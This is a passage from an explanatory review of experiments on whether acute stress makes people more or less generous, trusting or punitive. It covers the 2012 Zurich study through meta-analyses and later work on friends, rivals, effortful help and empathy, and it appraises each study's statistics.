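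Von Dawans and colleagues put 25 men through both conditions, a week apart. Cortisol roughly tripled in the stress condition and fell slightly in the control condition. Heart rate peaked 38 beats a minute above its starting level under stress, but also rose 17 beats in the control condition. The men were therefore calmer in the control condition than under stress, but not at rest.

### The 2012 experiment

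For their experiment on generosity, von Dawans and Heinrichs shortened the preparation to 5 minutes and fitted two rounds of decisions about money into the procedure. The men therefore made their choices during the stress or just after it.

| Minutes from the start | Stressed men | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Speeches to the jury | Reading aloud together |
| 12 to 17 | First 12 decisions | First 12 decisions |
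| 17 to 25 | Subtraction, with interruptions | Easy counting |
| 25 to 30 | Last 12 decisions | Last 12 decisions |
| After 30 | Attention test | Attention test |

The researchers recruited 72 healthy male students in Zurich and left out anyone studying psychology or economics. They later excluded three men with high levels of anxiety symptoms and two whose cortisol was unusually high from the start. That left 34 men in the stress group and 33 controls, with an average age of 21.

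The participants played with a separate group of 72 students who had not been through either procedure. These students arrived later, and no player learned whom he was playing with. Von Dawans and Heinrichs chose this design to avoid a "misery loves company" effect, in which a stressed man is kind to another only because both have just suffered in front of the same jury.

Each man made his 24 decisions on paper. He played four rounds each of sharing, trusting, returning a share and punishing an unfair offer, with different sums each time, and eight rounds of the lottery. When a decision depended on another player's move, the man said in advance what he would do. His score in each social game was the number of times out of four that he shared, trusted, returned a share or punished.

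The table gives each difference as an SMD, with rough 95% intervals calculated from the effect sizes and the number of men in each group.

| Behaviour | SMD | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.62 | 0.13 to 1.11 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.60 | 0.11 to 1.09 |
| Sharing | 0.57 | 0.08 to 1.06 |
| Punishment | −0.10 | −0.58 to 0.38 |
| Risk in the lottery | −0.07 | −0.55 to 0.41 |

An SMD of 0.6 means the average stressed man was more prosocial than nearly three quarters of the controls, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Trustworthiness, arguably a better measure of caring than trust, rose by about as much. The stressed men didn't gamble noticeably more in the lottery, so a general taste for risk probably doesn't explain their trust. They also did as well as the controls on the attention test, so they are less likely to have shared because they were too flustered to think about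 the money.

The intervals don't quite support von Dawans and Heinrichs's description of the effect as highly specific to prosocial behaviour. Stress could have reduced punishment by half a standard deviation, or increased it by more than a third of one, and an experiment of this size might easily have missed either. Refusing an unfair offer was also the only aggressive option the men had, and they had no way to flee.

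### Why the result surprised people

Von Dawans and Heinrichs expected from Taylor's work that men would mainly fight or flee, and they presented their experiment as the first to show tend-and-befriend in men. The publicity made more of the result. The University of Freiburg said in a press release, *Stressed Men Are More Social* (2012), that the researchers had refuted "a nearly 100-year-old doctrine". Scientific American told its readers that acute stress may lead to friendlier behaviour "even in men".

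The result counts against the popular belief that stress always makes men aggressive, but it does not refute Cannon, whose theory was about how the body prepares for exertion. The stressed men's hearts sped up much as he would have expected. Geary and Flinn would presumably have been less surprised by the result than the journalists were. But even they had based their argument on fathers and allies, and the men in Zurich were generous to anonymous students who could do nothing for them.

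For the same reason, the experiment is an odd test of befriending. The theory is about people who seek company that can protect or comfort them, but a man who ticks a box to share 30 units with someone he will never knowingly meet gains no friend and no protection. One could argue that stress makes people friendlier in general, because friendliness usually leads to support in real life, and that the games pick up this tendency. That is a reasonable extension of the theory, but Taylor and colleagues had described a more selective response in women.

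Another possibility is that the men wanted to look good. They had just spent 12 minutes trying to impress two people who gave them no sign of approval, and the experimenters later typed their choices into a computer. Although the other players could not identify them, a man who felt he had made a fool of himself might still have wanted to seem decent to the experimenters. The controls had less reason to care, since nobody had been judging them. To separate this motive from an effect of stress itself, researchers would need to stress people without an audience.

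The bodily measurements were also inconclusive. Among the stressed men, those with faster heartbeats were more prosocial, with correlations of about 0.33 to 0.50, but neither cortisol nor the men's own ratings of stress were significantly related to their choices. Von Dawans and colleagues had used heart rate partly as a sign of engagement in the task, so perhaps the men who took the speech most seriously also took fairness seriously. Von Dawans and Heinrichs suggested that oxytocin was responsible but didn't measure it, so the experiment didn't test the part of Taylor's theory that relied most on animal research.

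### What 67 men can establish

The experimenters assigned the students to stress or control at random, so any difference between the groups is due to either the procedure or chance. Chance is harder to rule out than three significant results might suggest, because the same men produced all three scores. A group that happened to contain more generous men would have scored higher on all of them. Each result had a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that if stress had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in about one in fifty experiments. None of the three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for testing five outcomes.

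Von Dawans and Heinrichs also assigned whole sessions of six men to one condition or the other. There were only 12 sessions, but they analysed the 67 men as separate individuals. Men in the same session heard the same speeches and faced the same jury on the same evening, so their choices may have been more alike than those of men from different sessions. If only a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between sessions, the intervals for all three prosocial behaviours would extend to about zero. The partitions and the ban on talking probably kept this problem small, but the published results don't show how small.

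The experiment also included no women, and von Dawans and Heinrichs point out that it therefore can't show whether men tend and befriend as much as women do. Although the theory had been about women, its first direct test left open whether stressed women share more, a question researchers took up later.

The size of the effect is the least certain part of the result. With 34 men in one group and 33 in the other, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured SMD is above about 0.49. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment this small would detect it only a little more than one time in five, and whenever it did, the measured effect would be more than 50% too large. So even if stress did make these men kinder, the measured 0.6 is probably too high, and the near-zero average in the later meta-analysis by Nitschke and colleagues contradicts the result less than it seems to.

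## 2012 to 2024: experiments that disagree and no clear average effect

In the decade after the Zurich experiment, psychologists tested whether stress changes donations to charity, gifts to relatives, brain responses to pain and the behaviour of women. Stressed people gave more in some experiments and less in others, and sometimes stress made no detectable difference. When Nitschke and colleagues pooled 23 studies in 2022, the average effect on prosocial behaviour was close to zero.

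### Smaller donations and less trust

In 2013 Vinkers and colleagues put 80 men through either a group stress test or a control procedure, then had them make decisions about money, either straight away or 75 minutes later. In a dictator game where the recipient was a charity, the stressed men gave less than the controls. In a punishment game, stressed men who played 75 minutes later were less likely than controls to refuse a moderately low offer of 30%.

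Vinkers's group thought that in the later period the men followed their own financial interest more closely, possibly because they had more self-control. That would fit the delayed phase of the stress response, which favours deliberate control. But it doesn't explain the donations very well, because self-control should have been weak just after the stress, and the researchers found no sign that the drop in giving depended on timing.

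Steinbeis, Engert and colleagues (2015) suggested in *The effects of stress and affiliation on social decision-making* that the group procedure might have produced the earlier signs of befriending. Men who face a jury side by side may feel goodwill towards each other, and some of it could carry over to a stranger. Their study of 145 men therefore applied stress individually, and participants played with members of either their own group or another group. The stressed men trusted less than the controls and were less willing to pay to punish someone. Men who played with the other group returned less money and punished more spitefully, but stress had no detectable effect on this favouritism.

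Steinbeis and colleagues concluded that stress may trigger fight-or-flight when people have no company. But company can't be the whole explanation, because the men in the charity experiment had company and still gave less. In a later experiment in Vienna, men gave more after going through the stress alone in a brain scanner.

The drop in trust is also weak evidence that the men cared less. They had become more socially anxious, and a man who expects a stranger to cheat him will keep his money even if he wishes the stranger well. The drop in punishment doesn't look much like fighting either, since an angry man should be more willing to punish.

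### Pictures of needles

The Vienna experiment tested whether stress makes people more generous by strengthening their empathy. Tomova, Majdandžić and colleagues, in *Increased neural responses to empathy for pain might explain how acute stress* (2017), had 76 men do mental arithmetic in a scanner. The stressed men worked against the clock and could not reach the required score. An experimenter kept telling them they were doing badly, and a webcam feed showed someone apparently watching them and taking notes. The controls did equally hard sums with no time limit or audience.

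All the men then looked at photographs of a hand. In some, a needle went into the hand and the men knew it hurt. In others, they saw a needle but knew the patient's hand was numb, so they had to overrule their first reaction. The rest showed a cotton bud touching the hand. The men rated how unpleasant each procedure was for the patient and how unpleasant it was to watch. In a separate task, they divided €10 with the next participant, whom they would never meet.

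Stress increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, which respond both to a person's own pain and to seeing someone else's. The stressed men also gave away more money, and those with more activity in the midcingulate cortex tended to give more. But Neuroscience News' *Stress Can Induce Empathy* reports that their brains responded just as strongly when the patient's hand was numb. Tomova and colleagues therefore think that stress strengthened the men's affective empathy but weakened their ability to take the patient's perspective. In the University of Vienna's press release *Stress can increase empathy*, Claus Lamm, who led the research, warns that stressed people may offer unwanted help, for example to someone crying for joy.

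The brain data could reflect alarm rather than concern for the other person. Both regions also respond to alarming things, and a man already on edge may react more strongly to any picture of a needle, whoever's hand it goes into. That would explain why the numb hand made no difference. The link between brain activity and giving is also only a correlation. The experimenters randomly assigned men to be stressed, but they did not assign how strongly each man's midcingulate cortex responded, and men who react strongly to needles may be more generous anyway.

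The result for giving is less secure than it looks because Tomova and colleagues tested only for an increase. A result can be significant in such a one-sided test with a p-value of up to 0.10 in an ordinary two-sided test. They justified this by saying earlier dictator games had consistently shown more giving under stress, but in one of the experiments they cited, Vinkers's, stressed men gave less.

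### The same test with women

In 2019 von Dawans, Ditzen and colleagues reported the first experiment to use the Zurich procedure and games with women, in *Effects of acute stress on social behavior in women*. They tested 120 women and analysed data from 94, of whom 44 had gone through the stress test. They left out 15 who had their period that day, because hormones vary over the cycle, and 11 others, mostly for high scores on a questionnaire about psychiatric symptoms. All the women played with other women who had not been through the stress test or the control procedure.

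The table compares the SMDs with those for men in 2012. The 95% intervals are rough calculations from the effect sizes and the numbers of women.

| Behaviour | Men, 2012 | Women, 2019 | Rough interval for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.61 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.00 to 0.82 |
| Sharing | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.10 to 0.92 |
| Punishment | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.46 to 0.36 |
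| Risk in the lottery | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Stressed women shared more and returned more, but the increase in trust was not statistically significant. Von Dawans and colleagues suggest that women may be warier of financial risk, since trusting someone can leave them with nothing. They may be right, but the experiments are too small to show that the sexes differ. The gap in trust between them is 0.42, with a rough interval from −0.2 to 1.1.

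The women also rated how much they wanted someone close to them to be there, and this wish grew under stress. The rating is arguably a better test of befriending than any of the games. A stressed woman can therefore want company and be generous to a stranger at the same time, but the experiment can't show whether one leads to the other.

### Two experiments with no detectable effect

If the tend-and-befriend theory is right, stress should increase generosity most toward family and friends. *How Do Stress and Social Closeness Impact Prosocial Behavior?* presents two experiments in which students decided how much money to donate to relatives, friends or strangers. In the first, 79 students decided either with or without time pressure. In the second, 94 students first went through the TSST-G or a control task. Students gave more to close relatives and friends than to strangers, but neither time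 pressure nor stress detectably changed how much they gave.

This is a problem for the theory, which is specifically about relatives and friends. But an experiment with 94 people, divided evenly, would miss a true effect of 0.4 about half the time, so it doesn't rule out an effect like the one von Dawans and colleagues found for trustworthiness in women.

Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) recruited 192 volunteers for *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* because they thought earlier samples were too small. They found no significant effect of stress on altruism, cooperativeness or what they call nastiness. If half the volunteers were stressed, an experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 0.6 in Zurich. But it would detect an effect of 0.2 less than a third of the time, so the title is too strong for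 the data.

### What the 2022 meta-analysis pooled

Nitschke and colleagues included studies that deliberately put people under acute stress, compared them with a control group and measured their choices in economic games. The results therefore don't apply to people with stressful lives, or to emergencies where somebody needs rescuing. The 23 studies had 2,197 participants, or about 96 each, and produced 77 effects. These contain less information than 77 independent experiments would, because many came from the same people. The Zurich men, for example, shared, trusted and returned money.

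The pooled SMD was −0.06 for prosocial behaviour and −0.11 for costly punishment, so stressed people gave and punished very slightly less. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even if every study measured the same underlying effect, the margin of error with 2,197 people would be about 0.08 either way. The true average could be a small increase or a small decrease, but a general increase of 0.6 is very unlikely.

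Nitschke and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on the participants' sex, the kind of stress, or the delay between the stress and the game. They detected no difference for any of the three. The lack of a detectable sex difference counts against the original idea that befriending is mainly a female response. The result for delay is surprising if the early and late phases of the stress response push behaviour in different directions, as Joëls and colleagues' account might suggest. But comparisons among only 23 studies are imprecise. Nitschke and colleagues could easily have missed, for example, a difference of 0.2 between the effects of stress on men and women.

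Whether the money went to a person or a charity did matter, as did the complexity of the decision. Individual experiments suggest how the recipient might matter. Stressed men gave less to a charity in 2013, while stressed men and women shared more with another player in the two von Dawans experiments. Bendahan and colleagues had already contrasted lower donations to charity with greater generosity towards people who are socially close. Complexity might matter because someone playing a trust game has to predict what another person will do, while someone sharing money only has to pick an option.

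These results are useful leads, but the studies that used a charity may also have differed from those that used a person in their sums, instructions or participants, and any of these differences could explain the results. To find out whether the recipient matters, experimenters need to vary it within a single study.

### How opposite effects can average to zero

An average near zero can arise in different ways. Suppose six experimenters each compare 50 stressed people with 50 controls. With groups this small, chance alone typically moves an SMD by about 0.2. The invented results below show what might happen if stress never changed giving, and if it made people more generous to a person but less generous to a charity.

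| Experiment | Recipient | SMD if stress has no effect | SMD if the recipient matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Person | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Person | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Charity | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 5 | Charity | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | Charity | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two sets of results look the same in the bottom row but differ in how widely they scatter. We can measure the scatter by dividing each result's distance from the average by 0.2, squaring that, and adding up the six squares. If chance were the only source of scatter, the total should be around 5, one less than the number of experiments. It is 4 in the column where stress has no effect and 26.5 in the other. Chance alone would produce a total of at least 26.5 less than once in ten thousand times.

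Heterogeneity is the meta-analysts' term for scatter beyond what chance would produce. They often express it as a percentage called I², which here is 0% for one column and about 81% for the other. When I² is high, the experiments are probably not all measuring the same effect, but I² alone isn't enough to tell why. In this example, the difference is explained by who receives the help, since the average effect is 0.40 for a person and −0.40 for a charity.

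Effects can also cancel out within each experiment, which this check will not detect. Suppose unstressed players give 30 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 18, and stress makes half of all people give 8 tokens more and the other half 8 fewer. Stressed players will still average 30 tokens in every experiment, so the results will be similar and I² will be low. Only the spread among stressed players will change, to a standard deviation of about 19.7, and a single experiment would rarely detect so small an increase. To identify the two groups, researchers would have to guess in advance what distinguishes them and measure it before anyone is stressed.

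In the experiment with women, the average may hide opposite effects in two groups. The overall effect of stress on punishment was −0.05, which looks negligible. But stressed women who were not taking hormonal contraceptives punished less than the controls, while those who were taking them punished more. The p-value for this contrast was 0.08, so it may well be due to chance.

However, an average near zero can also mean that stress has no real effect. If stress affected no one, about four of 77 results would still be statistically significant by chance, some positive and others negative. The finding about charities is a better reason to suspect real differences than a few striking experiments are. Nitschke and colleagues concluded that there is "currently no clear answer", which is a weaker claim than saying stress makes no difference.

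### Why other reviewers saw more generosity

By contrast, Duque, Cano‐López and Puig‐Pérez (2022) concluded in *Effects of psychological stress and cortisol on decision making and modulating factors* that people made more altruistic decisions after acute stress. They reviewed 18 studies from 2015 to 2020 that had measured cortisol, and also found that people with more cortisol tended to be more altruistic.

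Most of the disagreement probably comes from which studies they included. Duque and colleagues looked at decisions of all kinds, and only five of their 18 studies tested prosocial ones. With so few, adding or dropping one or two studies could change the overall impression. Their start date excluded the 2013 experiment in which stressed men gave less to charity, although it also excluded the 2012 result from Zurich.

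The reviews also used different methods. Duque and colleagues described the studies' findings, while Nitschke and colleagues calculated an average based on the size of each effect. Suppose three of five small experiments find a significant increase in giving and the other two find a decrease that is not quite significant. A reviewer who counts only significant results will find three in favour and none against, even though the average effect may be close to zero. The larger pooled analysis by Nitschke and colleagues is therefore the better guide to the general effect of stress on giving.

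The link with cortisol is also uncertain. In Zurich, cortisol was not significantly related to the men's choices, and Steinbeis and colleagues found that trust was related to men's cortisol levels on arrival, not to how much they rose under stress. Oswald and colleagues calculated 36 correlations between the stress response and prosocial choices, and only one was significant. That correlation was in the opposite direction, with participants whose cortisol rose more sharing less with their peers, but chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 36.

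Chrusciel and colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2024, limited to experiments that used the Trier Social Stress Test. One of them, Kluwe-Schiavon (2023), had already deposited the data as *The Effects of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making*, with a summary of the findings. He describes 27 studies and concludes that acute stress "tends to increase cooperation", with more altruistic and generous choices. That sounds closer to Duque and colleagues' findings than to Nitschke and colleagues'. But Oswald and colleagues cite the published meta-analysis, along with Nitschke and colleagues, as evidence that stress doesn't consistently make people more or less prosocial.

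The two readings are compatible if "tends to" means that more experiments showed an increase than a decrease. The summary gives no average effect size, and some of the 27 studies are on decisions that affect nobody else, so the claim about cooperation must rest on fewer than 27. Nitschke and colleagues found no difference between the effects of different kinds of stress, although the Trier test's disapproving jury may give people a reason to look good that holding a hand in cold water does not. The 2024 analysis is thus a reason to keep open the possibility of a modest increase after social stress, but it is probably not independent support for Duque and colleagues, because both groups drew on the same small pool of experiments.

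## 2015 to 2026: who is helped, what help costs and who is helping

Even if stress has no average effect on generosity, it could still change how much people help a friend, a rival or a charity. Since 2015, psychologists have increasingly varied who receives the help and what the helper has to give up, and measured the helper's personality beforehand. The effect of stress does seem to depend on who receives the help. The findings about personality are harder to trust, because most of them depend on how strongly each person reacted to stress, which experimenters can't assign at random.

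### Generosity to friends

In *A friend in need* (2015), Margittai, Strombach and colleagues thought the Zurich experiment and the 2013 one might have had conflicting results because the recipients differed. They expected stress to make men more generous, but only to people close enough to support them.

Seventy-eight men saw a line of 101 icons, with the man himself at one end, the person closest to him at position 1, and a stranger he might meet on the street at position 100. Each man named real people for six positions from 1 to 20. After the TSST-G or a calmer version of it, he made 24 decisions about how to divide €13, €15 or €17 with people at eight distances. The experimenters carried out one of these decisions, so a friend might receive a cheque. About half the men made their decisions 20 minutes after the stress began, and the others at 90 minutes.

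People usually share less as social distance grows, and a simple equation describes the decline well:

v = V / (1 + kD)

Here D is the distance and v is the percentage of the money that the man shares. V is his generosity to the people closest to him, and k is how fast that generosity falls with distance. If V is 80% and k is 0.05, he shares 76% with the closest person, 40% with someone at position 20 and 13% with a stranger.

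At 20 minutes, V was higher among the stressed men than among the controls. The test statistic implies an SMD of about 0.8, although the published figure is 1.07. At 90 minutes, V was slightly lower among the stressed men, but the difference was not significant. This pattern roughly fits Joëls and colleagues' account of the early and late phases of the stress response.

Margittai and colleagues concluded that stress makes men more generous only to people close to them, but their evidence for the "only" is indirect. If V rises by a fifth and k stays the same, giving rises by a fifth at every distance, including to strangers. k must also rise for friends alone to benefit, and the experimenters found no significant change in it. But total giving across all distances didn't rise, which suggests that strangers got little or nothing extra. The TSST-G experiment with relatives, friends and strangers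 found no increase in giving to friends, so that effect needs to be replicated.

Mood might also explain the result. The stressed men were in a better mood after the procedure than before it, and didn't rate themselves as significantly more stressed than the controls did. Margittai and colleagues think the men were relieved that the ordeal was over. That relief, rather than a need for support, might have made them generous to their friends, and it too would have worn off by 90 minutes.

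The men's hormone levels didn't predict their generosity to close others, so Margittai et al. (2018) used drugs to test the effects of cortisol and noradrenaline. According to the summary in *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation* (Schweda, Faber and colleagues, 2019), raising cortisol activity made men more generous to people close to them, and yohimbine, which boosts noradrenaline, counteracted this. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters controlled the hormones, but a drug produces only part of a stress response, without the jury or the relief.

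### Shared pain between strangers

Friends also share each other's pain more readily than strangers do, and stress may be part of the reason. In the experiments in *Reducing Social Stress Elicits Emotional Contagion of Pain*, students held a hand in ice water and rated how much it hurt. They did this for 30 seconds alone and then again beside another student, according to *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research*, a review of methods. Students reported more pain beside a friend than alone, but being beside a stranger did not increase their pain.

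The researchers then gave pairs of strangers metyrapone, a drug that stops the body from making cortisol, and the strangers shared pain as friends did. The drug had a similar effect in mice. A mouse with a stomach ache from dilute acid writhes more beside a cagemate in the same state, but beside a stranger it does so only if both have had the drug. Playing the video game Rock Band together for fifteen minutes had the same effect on students as metyrapone, while playing it alone had no effect, according to McGill Reporter's *The secret of empathy*.

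This seems to be the opposite of the Vienna finding that stress strengthened men's brain responses to a stranger's pain. But the Vienna men were looking at photographs, and their stress came from arithmetic. In the ice-water experiment, the stranger was in the room and was probably part of what made the students tense. Stress may strengthen people's reactions to a picture of a needle while making them guarded with a stranger beside them. Neither experiment shows whether sharing a stranger's pain would lead people to help.

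Strangers may change how a mouse's brain responds to the stress hormone more than they raise the amount of it. *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion*, a later study of male mice, replicated the metyrapone result. But mice paired with strangers had no more of the hormone in their blood than mice with cagemates or mice alone. They did have more active receptors for it in the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain.

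### Political rivals and unfriendly judges

If stress makes people favour those close to them, it might also make them hostile to outsiders. Schweda and colleagues tested both ideas at once with 100 men and 102 women. Each participant joined a group of three whose members supposedly had similar political views. The experimenters said the opposing group's views were radically different.

Participants divided their money among three pools. A participant who put €5 in the first pool kept it. Putting €5 in the second gave each member of the participant's own group €2.50. Putting €5 in the third did the same but also took €2.50 from each of the three rivals, so harming the rivals cost the participant nothing extra.

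On average, people put €4.17 into the pool that helped their own side and €1.51 into the one that also hurt the rivals. Stress didn't detectably change either amount. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.5 times as likely if stress had no effect as if it had one. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect almost every time, but a small one remains possible.

People whose hearts sped up more put more into the pool that hurt the rivals and less into the friendlier one. But a salivary enzyme that also marks the fast stress response showed no such correlation. Higher cortisol was associated with more generosity to one's own group only in an exploratory analysis that accounted for testosterone. These correlations are too inconsistent to outweigh the finding that stressed and unstressed participants did not differ.

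The result doesn't necessarily contradict the one for friends, because the participants' own "group" consisted of strangers with supposedly similar politics, who couldn't offer much comfort. But the result counts against the broader idea that stress automatically makes people distinguish more sharply between "us" and "them".

Oswald and colleagues had 121 young adults play the Zurich games after the TSST-G, first with other participants and then with members of the jury that had just stared at them in silence. Each score below is the number of times out of four that participants chose the behaviour. The SMDs are calculated from the averages and standard deviations.

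| Behaviour | Toward peers | Toward jurors | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.52 | 2.02 | 0.35 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.06 | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| Sharing | 2.83 | 2.27 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 0.54 | 0.74 | −0.18 |

Participants treated their peers better in all four games, and men and women did so to a similar degree. The paper's title calls their behaviour toward the jurors "fight-or-flight", which seems too strong, because participants still shared with them more often than not and seldom punished them.

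The experiment can't show that stress caused the difference, because everyone went through the stress test. Even without stress, students might share less with a staff member in a white coat than with a fellow student. Everyone also played with the peers first, so boredom or a guess about what the experimenters expected could have lowered the later scores. If stress were responsible, the people who reacted most strongly should arguably have shown the largest gap between peers and jurors, but none of cortisol, heart rate or felt stress predicted the gap. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest adding an unstressed group and a friendly jury.

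### Squeezing a handle for Thomas

Paul Forbes and colleagues tested help that takes effort instead of money in *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*. They analysed data from 91 men, 46 of whom had done stressful arithmetic in a brain scanner. Each man then chose repeatedly between resting for one credit and squeezing a hand grip for two to ten credits. Each squeeze required 30% to 70% of his maximum strength for a second. On half the trials he earned credits for himself, and on the other half for the next participant, whom he knew only as Thomas and would never meet.

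Helping Thomas cost no money, so a stronger desire for money couldn't by itself make a man less willing to help. The trials in which the men worked for themselves also showed how stress affected their willingness to make an effort in general.

At the two lowest levels of effort, the unstressed men worked about as often for Thomas as for themselves, while the stressed men worked more often for themselves. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the groups was significant at only one of the five levels, 40% of maximum strength. It was also significant when the researchers combined the two lowest levels, but they hadn't planned that analysis.

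Stress mainly affected the easy favours that people usually do for a stranger without much thought. At higher effort levels, the unstressed men also put themselves first, which left less room for stress to widen the gap. Forbes and colleagues add that stress may have made men less willing to do hard work for anybody, which could have hidden a specific effect on helping.

The title claims slightly more than this. The main comparison is between what the men did for themselves and for Thomas. That gap can widen because the men work less for Thomas or more for themselves. Tests of the overall willingness to work found no significant difference between the groups at any level of effort.

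The journal's reviewers, whose comments appear with *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, worried that the stressed men were simply tired. These men had done hard arithmetic before each block of trials and might have welcomed a chance to rest. They did rate the squeezing as more physically demanding by the end. However, the men whose ratings rose most didn't choose to work less often, and willingness declined at a similar rate in both groups over the six blocks. When they chose to squeeze, both groups succeeded about 98% of the time. Fatigue therefore seems an unlikely explanation, though the experiment can't exclude it.

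A second, more serious objection concerns the sample size. The researchers chose it to detect an effect of stress on the gap between self and other, but their main result also depends on effort, and such three-way patterns usually take many more participants to establish. Forbes and colleagues accepted the point and called for a larger replication. Until someone runs one, the result is interesting, but it comes from 91 men and concerns one level of effort.

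Help can also take mental effort. Scimex's *When under stress we may be more likely to help a victim* describes a 2024 experiment by Huagen Wang and colleagues. About half the participants held their hands in ice water for three minutes, and then all of them witnessed an injustice in a game. The stressed people were less willing to punish the offender and more willing to help the victim. The researchers think punishment takes more deliberation than helping. If so, stress may shift people toward the easiest response, which in this experiment was helping the victim.

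### Help that might hurt

Rescuers often risk the same harm as the victim. Joana Vieira and Andreas Olsson studied this risk in *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans* (2022). In a scanner, 49 people watched what they thought was a live video of another participant about to get electric shocks. A coloured circle showed how many shocks were coming and moved across the screen as the shocks approached. The experimenters asked for a decision on whether to help, either at the start, when the threat was still distant, or just before the shock.

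If the participant refused to help, the other person always got the shock. If the participant helped, there was about a 70% chance that both would get it. This kind of help is odd because it raises the expected total number of shocks. In a trial with one shock, the other person's expected number falls from 1 to 0.7, but the participant's rises from 0 to 0.7, so the total goes from 1 to 1.4.

In an earlier experiment with 98 people, the same research group had found more helping when the shock was imminent. This time the difference was not significant, although 27 people helped more under imminent threat and 11 helped more under distant threat. The sample was smaller, and Vieira and colleagues had told participants to balance how often they helped and refused, which could easily have masked the effect.

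The researchers then examined whether activity in each brain region followed the other person's distress or the participant's own sense of threat. They compared every pair of trials to see whether trials that felt more different also produced more different patterns of activity. Participants helped more often if the patterns in their left amygdala and left insula closely followed their own sense of threat. The researchers found no such link for the other person's distress.

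People who described themselves as more concerned for others helped less. Helping in this game increased the total amount of pain, so this doesn't necessarily mean they were callous. For the same reason, the game is a poor guide to rescues in which the helper can do more good than harm.

The brain result goes against the assumption that fear for oneself makes people help less. Vieira and colleagues think that the circuits for self-defence also support the defence of others. They cite experiments in which rats given anti-anxiety drugs helped less. Buchanan and Preston similarly propose that the circuits that make a mother rat retrieve her pups can also drive a person to enter a burning building to save a stranger. The human evidence for either idea is still mostly correlational. For example, people who pay closer attention to everything on the screen might both register the threat more precisely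 and help more.

Two other studies had similar findings. Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, found that the prospect of electric shocks helped groups to keep cooperating. *Acute anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic* linked anxiety to more everyday altruism in four samples surveyed a week apart in March and April. The pandemic study relied on people's own reports of their good deeds and surveyed different people each week. Anxiety may have led people to help more, or going out to help may have given people more reason to be anxious.

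### Empathic people and good mind-readers

A popular idea is that stress brings out people's true character. In one version, stress weakens deliberation and people follow their first impulse, so kind people should become kinder and selfish people more selfish.

Azulay, Guy and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving*, found some support for this. In their study, 123 people filled in an empathy questionnaire and, about three days later, took either the Trier test, individually, or a calm version of it. Each then got a box with ten one-shekel coins and put the coins they wanted to give another student into an envelope. Stress had no detectable effect on giving overall, but a larger rise in cortisol went with more giving among empathic people and less giving among less empathic people. The pattern was clear in women but not significant in men.

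Schulreich and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in *Altruism under Stress* (2022). Men and women donated to charities before and after a stressful task or a control task. Again, stress itself made no difference. But among people who were good at mentalizing (working out what others think and feel), those with a larger rise in cortisol donated less. Cortisol made no difference among poor mentalizers.

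Forbes and colleagues had also measured how participants divided money in a separate test. Men who had been selfish in that test did relatively less for Thomas the more stressed they felt, whereas more generous men showed no such pattern.

| Study | Trait | Recipient | What went with a stronger stress response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azulay and colleagues | Empathy, from a questionnaire | Another student | More giving by empathic people, less by others |
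| *Altruism under Stress* | Mentalizing, from a task | Charities | Smaller donations by good mentalizers |
| *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* | Generosity in dividing money | The next participant | Relatively less help from selfish men |

The first two results don't directly contradict each other. Mentalizing is a form of cognitive empathy, which can occur without concern. In Azulay's study, the pattern appeared in the questionnaire's empathic concern section but wasn't significant in its perspective-taking section. The recipients also differed, and who the recipient was mattered in the meta-analysis by Nitschke and colleagues.

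Good mentalizers had also given more before the stress, as Scimex's *Altruistic people become more selfish when put under stress* notes, so their donations had more room to drop. Someone who donates almost nothing can't give much less, so the lack of a drop among poor mentalizers may not be good evidence of how they react to cortisol. Schulreich and colleagues instead point to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. In good mentalizers whose cortisol rose, activity there became less predictive of how much they would donate. The researchers take this as a sign that the brain was less clearly representing the value of donating.

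But the difference between concern and mentalizing can't explain every result. Azulay and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues that measured empathic concern and found that higher cortisol went with less generosity. They suggest that the group version of the stress test, which Zhang used, may feel different from facing a jury alone. That is possible, but with so few studies, some difference in procedure could explain almost any disagreement.

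As in the Vienna experiment, the experimenters assigned the stressful task but not the response to it. This is a more basic problem, because women whose cortisol rises sharply may differ from others in other ways, for example by caring more about what people think of them. When Azulay and colleagues used the random assignment instead of cortisol, the link between stress, empathy and giving was no longer significant (p = 0.17). The same happened in Forbes's experiment when the researchers used the assigned group instead of felt stress (p = 0.37). These tests are less sensitive, because some people stay calm in front of a jury and others find a brain scanner frightening, but they are the only ones that can clearly show that stress is the cause.

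Public accounts tend to leave out this distinction. In Neuroscience News' *Stress Can Make You More Selfish*, Anita Tusche, who worked on the charity study, suggests that reducing stress might make people more altruistic, though she says this needs more research. In that study, people who didn't do the stressful task weren't detectably more generous than those who did.

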